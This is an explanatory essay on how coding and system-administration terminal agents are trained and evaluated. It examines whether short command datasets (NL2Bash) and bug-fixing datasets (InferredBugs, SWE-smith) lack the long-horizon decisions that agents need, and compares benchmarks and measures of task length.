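# Long-horizon training for coding and system-administration agents, and what short command and bug-fixing datasets leave out

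## Terminal agents, their training data and the claim to be tested

A terminal agent is a language model that works on a computer through the command line. It issues a command, reads the output, and repeats until it signals that the task is done. Programmers use these agents to debug code, configure servers, process data and train other models. Products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor depend on terminal agents.

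Some open-source developers train terminal agents on short tasks, such as writing one shell command from a written description or fixing one known bug. These tasks are plentiful and easy to check. However, *LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, suggests that they may not teach what complex work on a whole system requires.

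### How a terminal agent works

The model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, sends the model the task, extracts the command from its reply, runs it in the terminal and sends back the output. Each such exchange is a turn. Terminus-2, the harness behind many published results, requires replies in JSON, a structured text format. If a reply is missing or malformed, the harness issues a warning and queries the model again, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI.

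Suppose the task is to make the web server nginx serve the site in `/srv/site` on port 8080. Here is an invented attempt, with the outputs shortened.

| Turn | Command | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `curl -I localhost:8080` | Connection refused |
| 2 | `nginx -t` | invalid number of arguments in "root" directive in site.conf:5 |
| 3 | `sed -i 's#/srv/site$#/srv/site;#' /etc/nginx/conf.d/site.conf && nginx -t` | test is successful |
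| 4 | `nginx && curl -I localhost:8080` | 403 Forbidden |
| 5 | `chmod -R o+rX /srv/site && curl -I localhost:8080` | 200 OK |

The agent first confirms that nothing answers on the port. It then runs nginx's configuration check, which reports a line with a missing semicolon, and adds the semicolon. Once the server is running, it can't read the site's files because it lacks permission, a fault that the first one had hidden. The agent can fix this with `chmod`, which introductions to the shell usually cover, but it needs the previous four turns to know that the command is called for here.

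A trajectory is the full turn-by-turn record of such an attempt. The environment is the container in which the attempt takes place, with its files, programs and settings. When the agent declares the task done, a set of tests called the verifier checks the final state. Here, the tests might request the page and compare it with the file on disk. Only the final state counts, so an agent that reaches it in thirty turns gets the same mark as one that reaches it in five.

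### Imitation and trial

Developers train terminal agents in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) they let a strong model, the teacher, attempt many tasks, record its trajectories, discard the bad ones, and train another model to reproduce the teacher's actions. The training minimises a loss of this form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right], \qquad h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

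Here $\tau$ is a trajectory of $T$ turns from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $x$ is the task description, $a_t$ is the teacher's action at turn $t$, and $o_t$ is the output that followed. $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the teacher's action given $h_t$, everything that had happened up to then. An action is a string of tokens, so its log-probability is a sum over those tokens. The terminal's outputs serve only as context, and the model is not trained to predict them.

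The loss is a sum with one term per turn. Each example in a dataset of single commands therefore yields one term, and the history in that term is just the task description. The trajectories that Peng and colleagues collected average 27.4 turns. A trajectory of that length yields about 27 terms, and the last is conditioned on more than twenty earlier commands and their results. However, the histories always come from the teacher, so the model isn't trained on what to do after a mistake that only it would make.

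Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own attempts at the tasks instead of a teacher's. The verifier scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in better attempts more probable and those in worse ones less probable. The model therefore trains on histories that contain its own mistakes. The feedback is much less detailed, though, because each attempt gets a single score that doesn't show which commands raised or lowered it. RL also needs tasks that the model solves at least some of the time, because when every attempt fails equally, there are no better attempts to reinforce.

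Some methods fall between the two. After SFT, Peng and colleagues had their smallest model attempt each of 602 tasks twice. They kept the tasks where the two attempts passed different shares of the tests, and trained the model towards the better attempt of each pair.

### Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench

Most of the public evidence on terminal agents consists of scores on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark led by Stanford University and the Laude Institute. Merrill, Shaw, Carlini and colleagues described it in a 2026 paper of the same name. The first version appeared in May 2025 with 80 tasks, and version 2.0 came out in November 2025 with 89 harder ones. Every task runs in its own Docker container, an isolated and reproducible copy of a Linux system. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, each task also comes with a human-written solution and tests that check the container's final state.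 The tasks cover software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security.

In one task, the agent is given a folder of Yelp reviews and must train a text classifier. The model must be smaller than 150 MB, reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews the agent never sees, and be saved at a given path. The instructions specify a fastText model but give no steps for training it. In Vals AI's runs, an agent gets credit only if every test passes, and each attempt has a time limit but no turn limit.

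The developers released version 2.1 on 6 May 2026, with repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks, according to the release note from Terminal-Bench (2026). Nine tasks relied on outside resources that had changed since the benchmark was built. Eight allowed too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. For example, the instructions for one task specified a PostgreSQL query, but its tests checked for the output of Spark SQL, a different system. After the repairs, most agents scored higher, by as much as 12.1 percentage points, and each task was solved by at least one agent.

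Published training experiments often report scores on 2.0, and those scores are still valid as rankings. *Benchmarks as Software*, the audit behind the repairs, compared 19 agents on both versions and found almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.958).

The audit also found that Terminal-Bench scores depend on the harness and the budget for each task, which makes them harder to read as a measure of long-horizon skill. With the same OpenAI model, switching from the Codex harness to Terminus-2 lowered the score by up to 29.9 points, and a larger budget for each task closed the gap. Some agents that appear unable to finish long tasks have just run out of time. Peng and colleagues saw the same effect when they tried to reproduce the scores of a rival model, Nemotron-Terminal-32B. Their scores were lower than the original ones, and public reports from others suggested that a time limit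 sixteen times the default would explain the difference.

SWE-bench, the other standard benchmark, tests the repair of existing software. Its most used subset, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real issues from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the agent has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the project's files, and that unit tests determine whether the patch resolves the issue. The agent may also work through a terminal, and in Vals AI's runs the command line is its only tool. However, SWE-bench grades only the patch, whereas Terminal-Bench grades the final state of the machine, which may include a running service, a trained model or a changed permission.

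Whether bug-fixing in a real repository counts as a short task appears to depend on how length is measured. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 455 would take a person less than an hour, by estimated working time. But in Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 5 used about 1.09 million tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, compared with about 415,000 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The harnesses differed, so the two token figures are only roughly comparable.

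The best agents have nearly exhausted both benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's table with 97.0% on 1 September 2026, and the company has stopped running the test on new models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 the top figure depends on who ran the test and with which harness:

- The official leaderboard, Harbor's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), stood at 87.4%, give or take 1.8 points, on 3 September 2026.
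- Claude Opus 5.5 reached 87.6% with Terminus-2 in Vals AI's table of 1 October 2026.
- OpenAI's own result for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a configuration in which several agents share the work, was 91.9% in June 2026, as R&amp;D World (2026) reported.

Harder versions have since replaced 2.1. The Terminal-Bench team reported that the best agents solved about 34% of the 74 tasks in version 3.0 when it came out in July 2026. Version 4.0, from August, removed eight of those tasks and gave agents eight hours for each of the remaining 66. Version 4.1 keeps the same tasks but corrects the verifiers. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* includes an undated list in which the highest score on version 4.1 is 71.2%, for an agent called Copilot Fusion.

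Experiments on training data use much weaker models. Peng and colleagues trained their best model, which has 32 billion parameters, on 11,255 trajectories. It solved 18.5% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks in a single attempt, up from 4.5% before training. The companies behind the leading agents do not publish their training data or methods in usable detail, so nearly everything outsiders know about the effect of short and long training tasks comes from small open models like this one. It is uncertain whether these findings carry over to the strongest models.

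### The claim and its four premises

OpenThoughts-Agent is an open project that turned two existing datasets into interactive tasks: NL2Bash, which pairs English descriptions with shell commands, and InferredBugs, a collection of software bugs. The claim to be tested is Peng and colleagues' objection that such tasks centre on short command sequences and isolated repairs, "which may lack the latent long-horizon supervision signals necessary for complex system manipulation".

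Peng and colleagues did not define these signals. "Latent" presumably means that the signals are unlabeled and implicit in the order of a teacher's actions, as the reason for `chmod` is implicit in the first four turns of the nginx example. Their rules for filtering their own trajectories give some idea of what they had in mind. They kept attempts in which the agent changed its plan after an error, relied on actual output instead of assuming success, and persisted when a first approach failed.

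The sentence is hedged with "may" and appears in the related work section, and no experiment in the paper tests it. The paper's baselines include OpenThinker-Agent-v1, the model from the OpenThoughts project, which scores lower than all three LiteCoder models. But no comparison varies only the length of the tasks while keeping the base model, the teacher and the number of trajectories the same. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, OpenThinker-Agent-v1 scores 4.5% against 4.8% for the smallest LiteCoder model, a difference well within the variation between runs. On version 1.0 the gap is wider, at 11.3% against 14.7%, but many things other than task length could explain it.

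For the claim to hold, and for longer training data to be the answer, four things have to be true.

1. Short datasets omit certain decisions. A collection of single commands will include `chmod`, but no case in which an agent must infer from a 403 error, after a successful start, that permissions are now the obstacle. Reading the datasets can largely settle this point. The answer is less obvious than it looks, because the OpenThoughts team made its tasks interactive, and an agent can spend many turns on a task whose solution is one line.

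2. Long tasks depend on those decisions. Agents might instead fail at long tasks mainly because they do not know the software involved, or because the clock runs out. If so, better training in planning and recovery would gain them little.

3. A model trained on short data does not acquire these decisions by generalising. This is the premise on which the word "may" bears hardest. A base model has read manuals, error logs and forum threads in great numbers before its agent training begins, and a few thousand short tasks might be enough to bring that knowledge out. No inspection of a dataset can decide the matter. It takes an experiment that trains models on short tasks and tests them on long ones.

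4. Long trajectories supply the missing decisions. Length by itself is no guarantee. A trajectory may be long because the teacher repeated a failing command twenty times, which is why Peng and colleagues threw such cases out. And a teacher that never errs leaves behind no example of recovery, however long it works.

The premises can fail separately. If models generalise from short tasks to long ones, the gaps in short datasets are real but do little harm. Even if short datasets are inadequate, long trajectories may not be the solution, since a wider range of tasks, or RL on the model's own attempts, might fill the same gaps at lower cost.

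## What a single command or an isolated bug fix teaches

OpenThoughts-Agent drew its first training set from NL2Bash and InferredBugs, so those two datasets are the natural place to check whether short examples leave out certain decisions. Researchers built both before today's terminal agents existed, for models that give one answer and receive no feedback on its effect.

### NL2Bash

In *NL2Bash*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2018) set out to translate English sentences into commands for Bash, the most popular Linux shell. They hired ten freelancers who knew shell scripting to search forums, tutorials, blogs and course materials for commands. The freelancers copied each command and either copied or wrote a one-sentence description of it, at about 50 pairs an hour. They collected 12,609 pairs, of which 9,305 remained after filtering.

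The commands average 7.7 words and symbols. One description is a request for the five largest files in the current directory and its sub-directories. A matching command is `du -a . | sort -rh | head -n5`, which lists everything with its size, sorts the list from largest to smallest and keeps the first five lines.

The filters checked the commands' syntax but not their results. Another description is of a command to find all Java files in a directory tree that contain the word TODO. One of the commands paired with it is `grep -l "TODO" *.java`, which searches only the top directory. An agent that ran this command in a directory with subfolders could notice that files were missing, but the training pair includes no output for a model to learn from.

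Lin and colleagues also restricted the data to one-line commands that make sense on their own. They excluded redirection (reading input from a file or writing output to one), variable assignment, loops and functions, because these need to be interpreted in context. They also removed the prefix `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights. These were sensible simplifications for a translation task. But an agent often has to save a result for a later step, or work out that a step failed because it lacked administrator rights, and the filters removed most traces of both.

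NL2Bash covers 102 utilities but is skewed toward `find`, which appears 6,268 times. The next most common utility, `xargs`, appears 1,047 times, and the 52 rarest appear 984 times in total. The imbalance arose because the team began with a trial run that collected 5,413 commands containing `find`.

### InferredBugs

Jin, Shi and colleagues (2023) collected the bugs for *InferFix*, a paper written mostly at Microsoft. They ran the static analyser Infer, which looks for faults in source code without running it, and its C# counterpart over the change histories of about 6,200 open-source Java and C# projects. If a warning appeared before a change but not after it, they recorded the change as a fix for that bug.

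The dataset has about 11,600 patches for three types of bug:

- null pointer dereferences, where the code uses an object that may not exist
- resource leaks, where the code opens something, such as a file, and doesn't close it
- thread safety violations, where parallel parts of a program can interfere with each other's data.

The average patch is between 7 and 17 lines long, depending on the bug type and the language. Each bug is labeled with its type and the line where it occurs. Jin and colleagues trained a model to write the patch from a prompt containing this information and similar past fixes. Their model therefore never had to detect the bug or search for its cause. An agent has less searching to do when its instructions include more of this information.

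### From records to interactive tasks

To train agents on this material, the OpenThoughts team needed a machine for them to act on. Its launch post of 5 December, OpenThoughts-Agent (2025), defined a task as an instruction, a Dockerfile (which specifies how to build a container) and a verifier written as Python tests. A teacher model attempted the tasks in a terminal. The resulting SFT dataset has about 15,200 trajectories, according to the trained model's documentation page, *OpenThinker-Agent-v1*.

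The team compared 15 ways of obtaining instructions before choosing its sources. For each one, it generated about 10,000 tasks, had the small model GPT-5 Nano attempt every task once, and trained a model on the attempts. However, *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same project, ranked both NL2Bash and InferredBugs far below the best sources for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

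Even in a one-line task, the teacher can look at the files before it acts, read the output, check the result and decide that it has finished. SFT trains the model to imitate all of these steps, so OpenThoughts' data contains more than commands and patches.

But the conversion put every task in the release in a generic Ubuntu container, so no task begins on a machine with a half-configured server, a full disk or a service someone else left running. Collecting SFT trajectories also didn't require the tests, so a teacher's attempt could enter the dataset without proof that it had worked.

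Some InferredBugs trajectories may include unplanned installation work because of the generic container. If the container lacks the tools to compile a Java or C# project, the teacher must either install them or edit the code without compiling it.

The tests mattered more in the RL stage, which used only NL2Bash tasks. GPT-5 Mini varied the original descriptions and commands, wrote tests for the new tasks and ran them in a sandbox. The team then discarded every task that the stronger GPT-5-Codex failed, along with tasks whose tests were slow or gave inconsistent results. About 700 of 10,000 tasks remained. With tasks this simple, GPT-5-Codex probably fails more often because the test is faulty than because the problem is hard.

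### What the training changed

The final model, OpenThinker-Agent-v1, started from Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. OpenThoughts published these scores, all with the Terminus-2 harness. The last column shows scores on 70 easier terminal tasks that the project made for small models.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | OpenThoughts-TB-Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
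| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| OpenThinker-Agent-v1 | 4.9% | 15.7% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.9% | 5.7% | 10.2% |

OpenThoughts-Agent trained an 8-billion-parameter model on single commands and small bugs. The model then beat one four times its size that lacked this training on all three benchmarks. Nearly all of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added about two points on the project's own benchmark and one on SWE-bench Verified.

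It is less clear whether the model got much better at the work itself. Raoof and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B in several harnesses and reported its best result on each benchmark: 13.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 2.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Reporting the best of several results slightly overstates a model's ability. Still, the untrained model reached 13.2% in one harness and 0.7% in Terminus-2, which accepts only replies in a strict format, so it could evidently fix some bugs but struggled to use Terminus-2. Most of the rise from 0.7% to 15.7% could therefore come from learning to operate that harness.

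Short tasks seem to be enough to teach an agent to operate its harness, which it needs to do for tasks of any length. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the tasks are more varied, there is little evidence of any further skill. The trained model's score of 4.9% corresponds to about four of the 89 tasks, compared with about two for the untrained model in its best harness.

### How the larger bug-fixing sets are made

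Most public training data for coding agents comes from larger collections of bugs in Python projects. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds one such collection from pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a project. The tasks have the same form as those in SWE-bench.

The difficult part was getting the old code to run. Each version of a project depends on particular versions of other software, so Pan and colleagues configured these dependencies by hand. They kept a task only if the programmer's own patch passed more tests than the original code. The process took about 200 hours of human work and produced 2,438 tasks from 11 projects.

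Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reversed the order to make the work cheaper. They first built one working container for each project and then damaged the code inside it. An agent had up to 100 steps to install the project and run its tests, and a person then checked the installation, which took about seven minutes per project. Next, they created bugs in several ways:

- A language model inserted a mistake into a function, or rewrote the function from its description.
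- A script made random changes, such as removing a condition or swapping an operator.
- A language model undid the changes of an earlier pull request.
- A script combined several bugs from the same file or module.

SWE-smith kept a bug if it made at least one passing test fail. A language model then wrote an issue description, including code that reproduces the bug. The dataset cost $1,360 to make and has 50,137 tasks from 128 projects, with a median of five lines edited per bug.

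*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) also relies on synthetic data, whereas SWE-Gym uses issues and tests written by people. According to Raoof and colleagues, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith both choose a project that fits in a container, find or create a faulty version with failing tests, and generate a description of the problem. The agent must then make the tests pass.

For each dataset, the table gives its size, the number of trajectories used to train a 32-billion-parameter model, and that model's score on SWE-bench Verified. Yang and colleagues compiled these figures. The harnesses and teacher models differed, so the scores can't be used to rank the datasets.

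| Dataset | Tasks | Projects | Training trajectories | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 11 | 491 | 20.6% |
| R2E-Gym | about 4,600 | 10 | about 3,300 | 34.4% |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | 128 | 5,016 | 40.2% |

### Isolated is not the same as short

The trajectories in these collections are not especially short. Pan and colleagues report an average of about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens for the successful attempts they trained on. Yang and colleagues allowed their teacher model up to 75 steps. Raoof and colleagues trained a small model on attempts at SWE-smith tasks, and it averaged 20 replies and 31 tool calls per SWE-bench Verified task. Nearly all of those calls were shell commands. They report the length as 40.5 turns, apparently counting the replies and the terminal's outputs separately. The average in Peng and colleagues' long-horizon data is 27.4 turns, which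 is higher, but not by much.

Their phrase "isolated bug-fixing" describes such tasks more accurately than "short" does. The agent starts in a container where the project already runs, it usually looks for one fault, and the tests check only the code. A five-line patch can still take twenty turns, because the agent has to find the right five lines in a large project. The average project in SWE-Gym has about 970 non-test code files.

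Some bug-fixing tasks are less isolated. About 10,000 of the SWE-smith tasks combine several bugs, though always from one file or module. *SWE-Hub* (2026) describes a system that generates large numbers of local bugs and also faults involving dependencies between modules. An agent trained on these cross-module faults would practise tracing an error further from where it appears, but still within one codebase.

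Installation is the clearest omission. Pan and colleagues did it by hand, and Yang and colleagues gave it to an agent with a limit of 100 steps, more than they allowed for repairing a bug. In both cases, installation was finished before the agent's training task began, so the training trajectories contain the repair but not the system work that made it possible.

Bug fixing seems to teach some persistence. Before training, Pan and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model got stuck in a loop, repeating the same action three times in a row, on 29.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Training on the 491 trajectories reduced the rate by 4.6 to 18.6 percentage points across model sizes and two versions of the benchmark, except for the largest model on the easier version, where loops were already rare and became slightly more common. Since Peng and colleagues filter out such loops, bug fixes can also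 provide at least part of what they want from long trajectories.

### One example at three sizes

Here are three invented tasks that show where the gaps lie.

**Delete old logs.** The instruction is to delete all log files older than 30 days from an application's log folder. One command does it:

`find /srv/app/logs -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete`

`find` evaluates its conditions from left to right, so putting `-delete` first would delete everything in the folder. Because `-mtime` counts whole days, `+30` matches only files at least 31 days old.

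**Fix a failing parser test.** A Python function should convert "1h30m" to 5,400 seconds, but it returns 3,600 and a test fails. The agent runs the test, searches for the function, and finds that it returns after reading the first unit. It changes the code to add up all the units, and the test passes. It then runs the full test suite, and another test fails because "90", with no unit, used to mean 90 seconds and now gives zero. The agent corrects its edit, runs the suite again and stops.

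In one example task, an agent has to set up a git server that publishes a website. Each push should update the site, and everything should still work after a restart. The agent installs git, an SSH server and nginx, then creates an account and an empty repository. It writes a hook, a script that git runs after each push, to copy the files into the folder that nginx serves. The account needs permission to write to that folder, and nginx has to point to it.

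Suppose the agent forgets to make the hook executable. Git accepts the push but skips the script, with only a hint in its output, and visitors see the old page. The wrong branch, missing permissions or an nginx configuration that points to another folder could cause the same symptom. Or the agent might start nginx by hand without setting it to start at boot. The site would then pass every check until the first restart.

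The table shows which decisions a teacher's trajectory could supervise in each task, assuming all three are interactive. The original NL2Bash pairs would supervise only syntax and ordering within a command.

| Decision | Delete old logs | Fix the parser | Set up the git server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command syntax | Yes, nearly the whole task | A little, for searching and testing | Yes, for several programs |
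| Fault location | No | Yes, within one codebase | Yes, across git, permissions and nginx |
| Installation | No | No, the container is ready | Yes |
| Service state | No | No | Yes, now and after a restart |
| Ordering | Only within the command | A little: reproduce the fault, then edit | Yes, later steps need earlier ones |
| Verification | Optional: list the remaining files | Yes, with existing tests | Yes, but the agent must devise the check |
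| Undoing a wrong change | No, the files are gone | Yes, if the first edit is wrong | Yes, if a step goes wrong, possibly in several places |
| Knowing when to stop | Barely, after one command | Yes, when the full suite passes | Yes, after a push, a restart and another look at the page |

The entries for undoing a change assume a teacher that makes mistakes, which is more likely in a task with more steps.

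The premise largely holds for single commands but only partly for bug fixes, which cover fault location and verification well. Bug fixes leave out installation and service state, and they give little practice in ordering steps across programs or in devising a check when no tests exist.

Some of these gaps have causes other than length. A developer could write separate short tasks for installing nginx, making a script executable and setting a service to start at boot. Each would take a turn or two, and together they would cover most of the commands that the git server needs. But each task's instruction would tell the agent what to do next, and none would include a page that fails to load after the restart because of a command from fifteen turns earlier.

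## What counts as a long horizon

Researchers measure the length of a task in at least four ways: the number of turns, the number of tokens, the time a person would need, and the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the result of an earlier one. A dataset can be long by one measure and short by another.

### Acting on a partly hidden machine

At turn $t$ the machine is in a state $s_t$, which includes every file, setting and running process. The agent never sees the whole state. It has only the history $h_t$: the task description, its earlier commands and their outputs. A single turn then looks like this:

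$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad (s_{t+1}, o_t) \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The model picks an action $a_t$ based on the history. The machine, whose behaviour $P$ describes, then moves to a new state and prints the output $o_t$. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes terminal agents in nearly the same form. Since the verifier checks only the state, an agent can have good reason to think it has finished and still fail.

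In the nginx example, the permission fault was there from the start, but no output showed it until turn 4. The first output, "Connection refused", would have been the same if the server had stopped or was listening on another port. The agent must therefore use some turns to find out what state the machine is in, although someone who already knew could fix everything in one line.

Peng and colleagues also call the terminal partially observable and contrast it with the patch-writing tasks of SWE-bench. The two differ in degree, since an agent that fixes bugs also has to search through code it hasn't read.

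### The four measures

Turns are the easiest unit to count, but they vary in size because one reply can contain several commands. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) examines 15,389 trajectories from the teacher model DeepSeek-V3.2. In 48% of the turns that contained commands, the teacher both inspected the machine and changed something.

Tokens measure how much text a trajectory contains. Let $n_t(\tau)$ be the number of tokens in trajectory $\tau$ up to the end of action $t$. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, use this count to work out how many turns fit into a budget of $K$ tokens:

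$$H_K(\tau) = \max\{t : n_t(\tau) \le K\}$$

A budget of 8,000 tokens might cover forty turns if the commands print little, or only three if one of them prints a long log. A dataset with more turns can also have fewer tokens. One training set in *Terminal-Universe* (2026) has a median of 12 turns and 36,100 tokens, while another has a median of 14 turns and 30,400 tokens.

Human working time is the time a skilled person needs for the task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the best-known method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. Using ordinary averages would raise the figures by about 25%, according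 to a note on the method's limits from METR (2026). Human working time doesn't measure how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they solve, largely because they take fewer actions.

The fourth measure is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step depends on the one before it. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) call this the depth of the task in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*. In one of their examples, an agent has to find out whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. It needs one call to look up Google, two to find Instagram's parent and look it up, and one to compare the results. That makes four calls but a depth of three, because the Google lookup can happen at any time before the comparison.

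"Depends on" has two meanings here. A command may need something an earlier command did to the machine, as starting nginx requires that nginx is installed. Or the agent may need to read an earlier output before it can know which command to give. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, define dependence in a way that captures the need to read. Step $t$ depends on step $i$ if deleting step $i$ from the history makes the chosen action look clearly worse:

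$$Q(a_t \mid h_t \setminus i) < Q(a_t \mid h_t) - \delta$$

$Q$ is the expected final reward and $\delta$ is a threshold. The definition is exact but hard to apply, because nobody can observe $Q$ directly. Estimating it would probably require rerunning the agent many times from edited histories.

An agent needs separate turns only when it must read the output of one step before deciding on the next. Otani and colleagues had models write all their tool calls in advance, with later calls referring to the results of earlier ones, and revise the plan only if a call failed. On well-defined questions about databases and documents, this was as accurate as working step by step and used between a third and a half of the tokens. A long chain of commands may therefore contain only one decision. The need to read outputs is also what matters for training, because a model can learn to react to them only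 from trajectories in which the teacher did so.

There is indirect evidence that terminal tasks contain many such dependencies. Yuan and colleagues used three existing methods to split the work on Terminal-Bench 2.1 among several agents. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single agent scored 76.7%, and the split versions between 67.5% and 71.5%. But splitting mostly helped on two benchmarks of research and everyday tasks. Yuan and colleagues suggest that splitting breaks up the dependency chain in terminal tasks, although the effort of coordinating the agents may explain part of the loss.

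### Long tasks and long attempts

Turns and tokens measure the length of an attempt, which can be long because the agent did badly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague where a code repository was, copy it and start a server. The agent sent the question to the wrong person and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The attempt took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the only changes the agent made outside itself were renaming an account and sending a message.

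*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest effective actions an optimal agent would need to complete it. A simple task therefore still has a short horizon even if an agent takes fifty actions because it keeps failing. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) similarly measures horizon by the operations a task requires, and explicitly not by the depth of the chain or the number of calls an agent makes.

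For terminal tasks, these definitions also need to require that the optimal agent learn the hidden state from outputs. If the agent already knows that state, the nginx repair and many other repairs have a horizon of one, and the count is uninformative.

### Four hard cases

These invented tasks show how much the measures can differ. The figures are rough, and the last column counts only steps that require the agent to read an earlier output.

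| Task | Turns | Tokens | Human working time | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename 1,000 files one by one | 1,000 | Over 100,000 | Hours by hand, minutes with a loop | 1 |
| Repair a machine that will not boot | 6 | A few thousand | Half an hour | 6 |
| Compile a large program | 1, or many if the agent keeps checking | A few hundred, or far more if the log is printed | Three hours with the wait, a minute without | 1 |
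| Run a script of forty commands | 1 | About 1,500 | Half an hour or more | 1 |

When an agent renames a thousand files, no renaming depends on another, so it could do them in any order or in a single loop. METR would not count this as a long task, because it regards a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Wang, Bai and colleagues partly disagree. They lengthen some tasks by joining independent ones together, because the agent then has to switch between goals and check that work on one hasn't disturbed another. That reasoning is fair for a handful of different jobs, but it hardly applies to a thousand identical ones.

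**The machine that will not boot.** The agent lists the failed services and sees that a disk did not mount. The disk's log shows that the system can't find a disk with the expected ID, and a list of the disks shows that the ID has changed. The agent corrects the ID and tries to mount the disk, which reveals a damaged file system. Repairing it leaves a needed folder in `lost+found`, so the agent moves the folder back and restarts. The agent needs each of the first five outputs to justify its next step. The whole task takes only six turns, but it has by far the longest chain in the table.

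To compile a program, the agent makes one decision and then waits. If the harness returns control before the build finishes, each progress check adds a turn. Zou and colleagues account for this when they filter trajectories by giving no credit for waiting, repeated polling or mechanical loops.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines the length of a task as the number of turns multiplied by the number of steps per turn, so forty commands count as forty steps however the agent groups them. But if the agent could write all forty in advance without reading any output, the chain of dependent decisions has a length of one. If the choice of the tenth command depends on what the ninth prints, the agent has to guess, build a branch into the script, or stop to read the output. A trajectory with a successful script is an example of planning ahead, but not of responding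 to an unexpected result.

### How long the open datasets are

Zou and colleagues compared their dataset, TerminalHorizon, with nine open datasets of automatically generated terminal tasks. They sampled 300 tasks from each open dataset and ran them under the same teacher protocol. The table shows the number of turns per trajectory for six of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
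|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalHorizon | 40 | 52.82 | 98 |
| CLI-Gym | 12 | 15.60 | 30 |
| TerminalTraj | 6 | 12.63 | 26 |
| TMax | 6 | 9.66 | 14 |
| Terminal-Lego | 4 | 4.50 | 7 |
| Endless Terminals | 4 | 3.87 | 5 |

By this measure, datasets built for terminal agents are also short. Half of the TerminalTraj trajectories have six turns or fewer, and a minority of long ones raises the mean. SWE-Gym's bug-fixing trajectories average about 19 turns, more than those of any of the nine rival datasets, although they come from different teacher models and a different harness. Peng and colleagues' complaint about short tasks therefore applies to much more than NL2Bash and InferredBugs.

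Zou and colleagues designed TerminalHorizon to do well on the measure they use to compare it with its rivals. The gap is probably still real, since the median for TerminalHorizon is higher than the 90th percentile for any of the others. The exact figures are less reliable, because they depend on the teacher model. On a sample of 100 TerminalHorizon tasks, GLM-5.2 averaged 46.1 turns and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 53.5.

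Terminal-Lego suggests that the effect can be larger. The 15,389 DeepSeek-V3.2 trajectories, which appear to come from that paper, average about 7.9 turns, compared with 4.5 in Zou and colleagues' test.

Peng and colleagues' figure of 27.4 turns is therefore hard to place on this scale. They used two other teachers, MiniMax M2 and M2.1, and collected about 13% of their trajectories with harnesses other than Terminus-2. Their dataset is not among the ten, so nobody has measured it under the same conditions.

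### Feedback chains

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that more turns don't necessarily make better training data. They also report a measure closer to dependence, the feedback chain, which is the longest continuous run of actions in a trajectory that are linked by terminal feedback. In TerminalHorizon, the median feedback chain is 25 turns long and the median trajectory is 40. If the links are genuine, these trajectories are not just collections of short, unrelated jobs.

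The measure has several weaknesses. Zou and colleagues give no rule for deciding when feedback links two actions. They also report no values for the other datasets, so it is unclear whether 25 is unusually high. A link also seems easier to establish than dependence as Yuan and colleagues define it. An agent that reads "still running" and waits again is responding to feedback but barely making a decision. The measure may also miss a link between distant turns, because the run has to be continuous.

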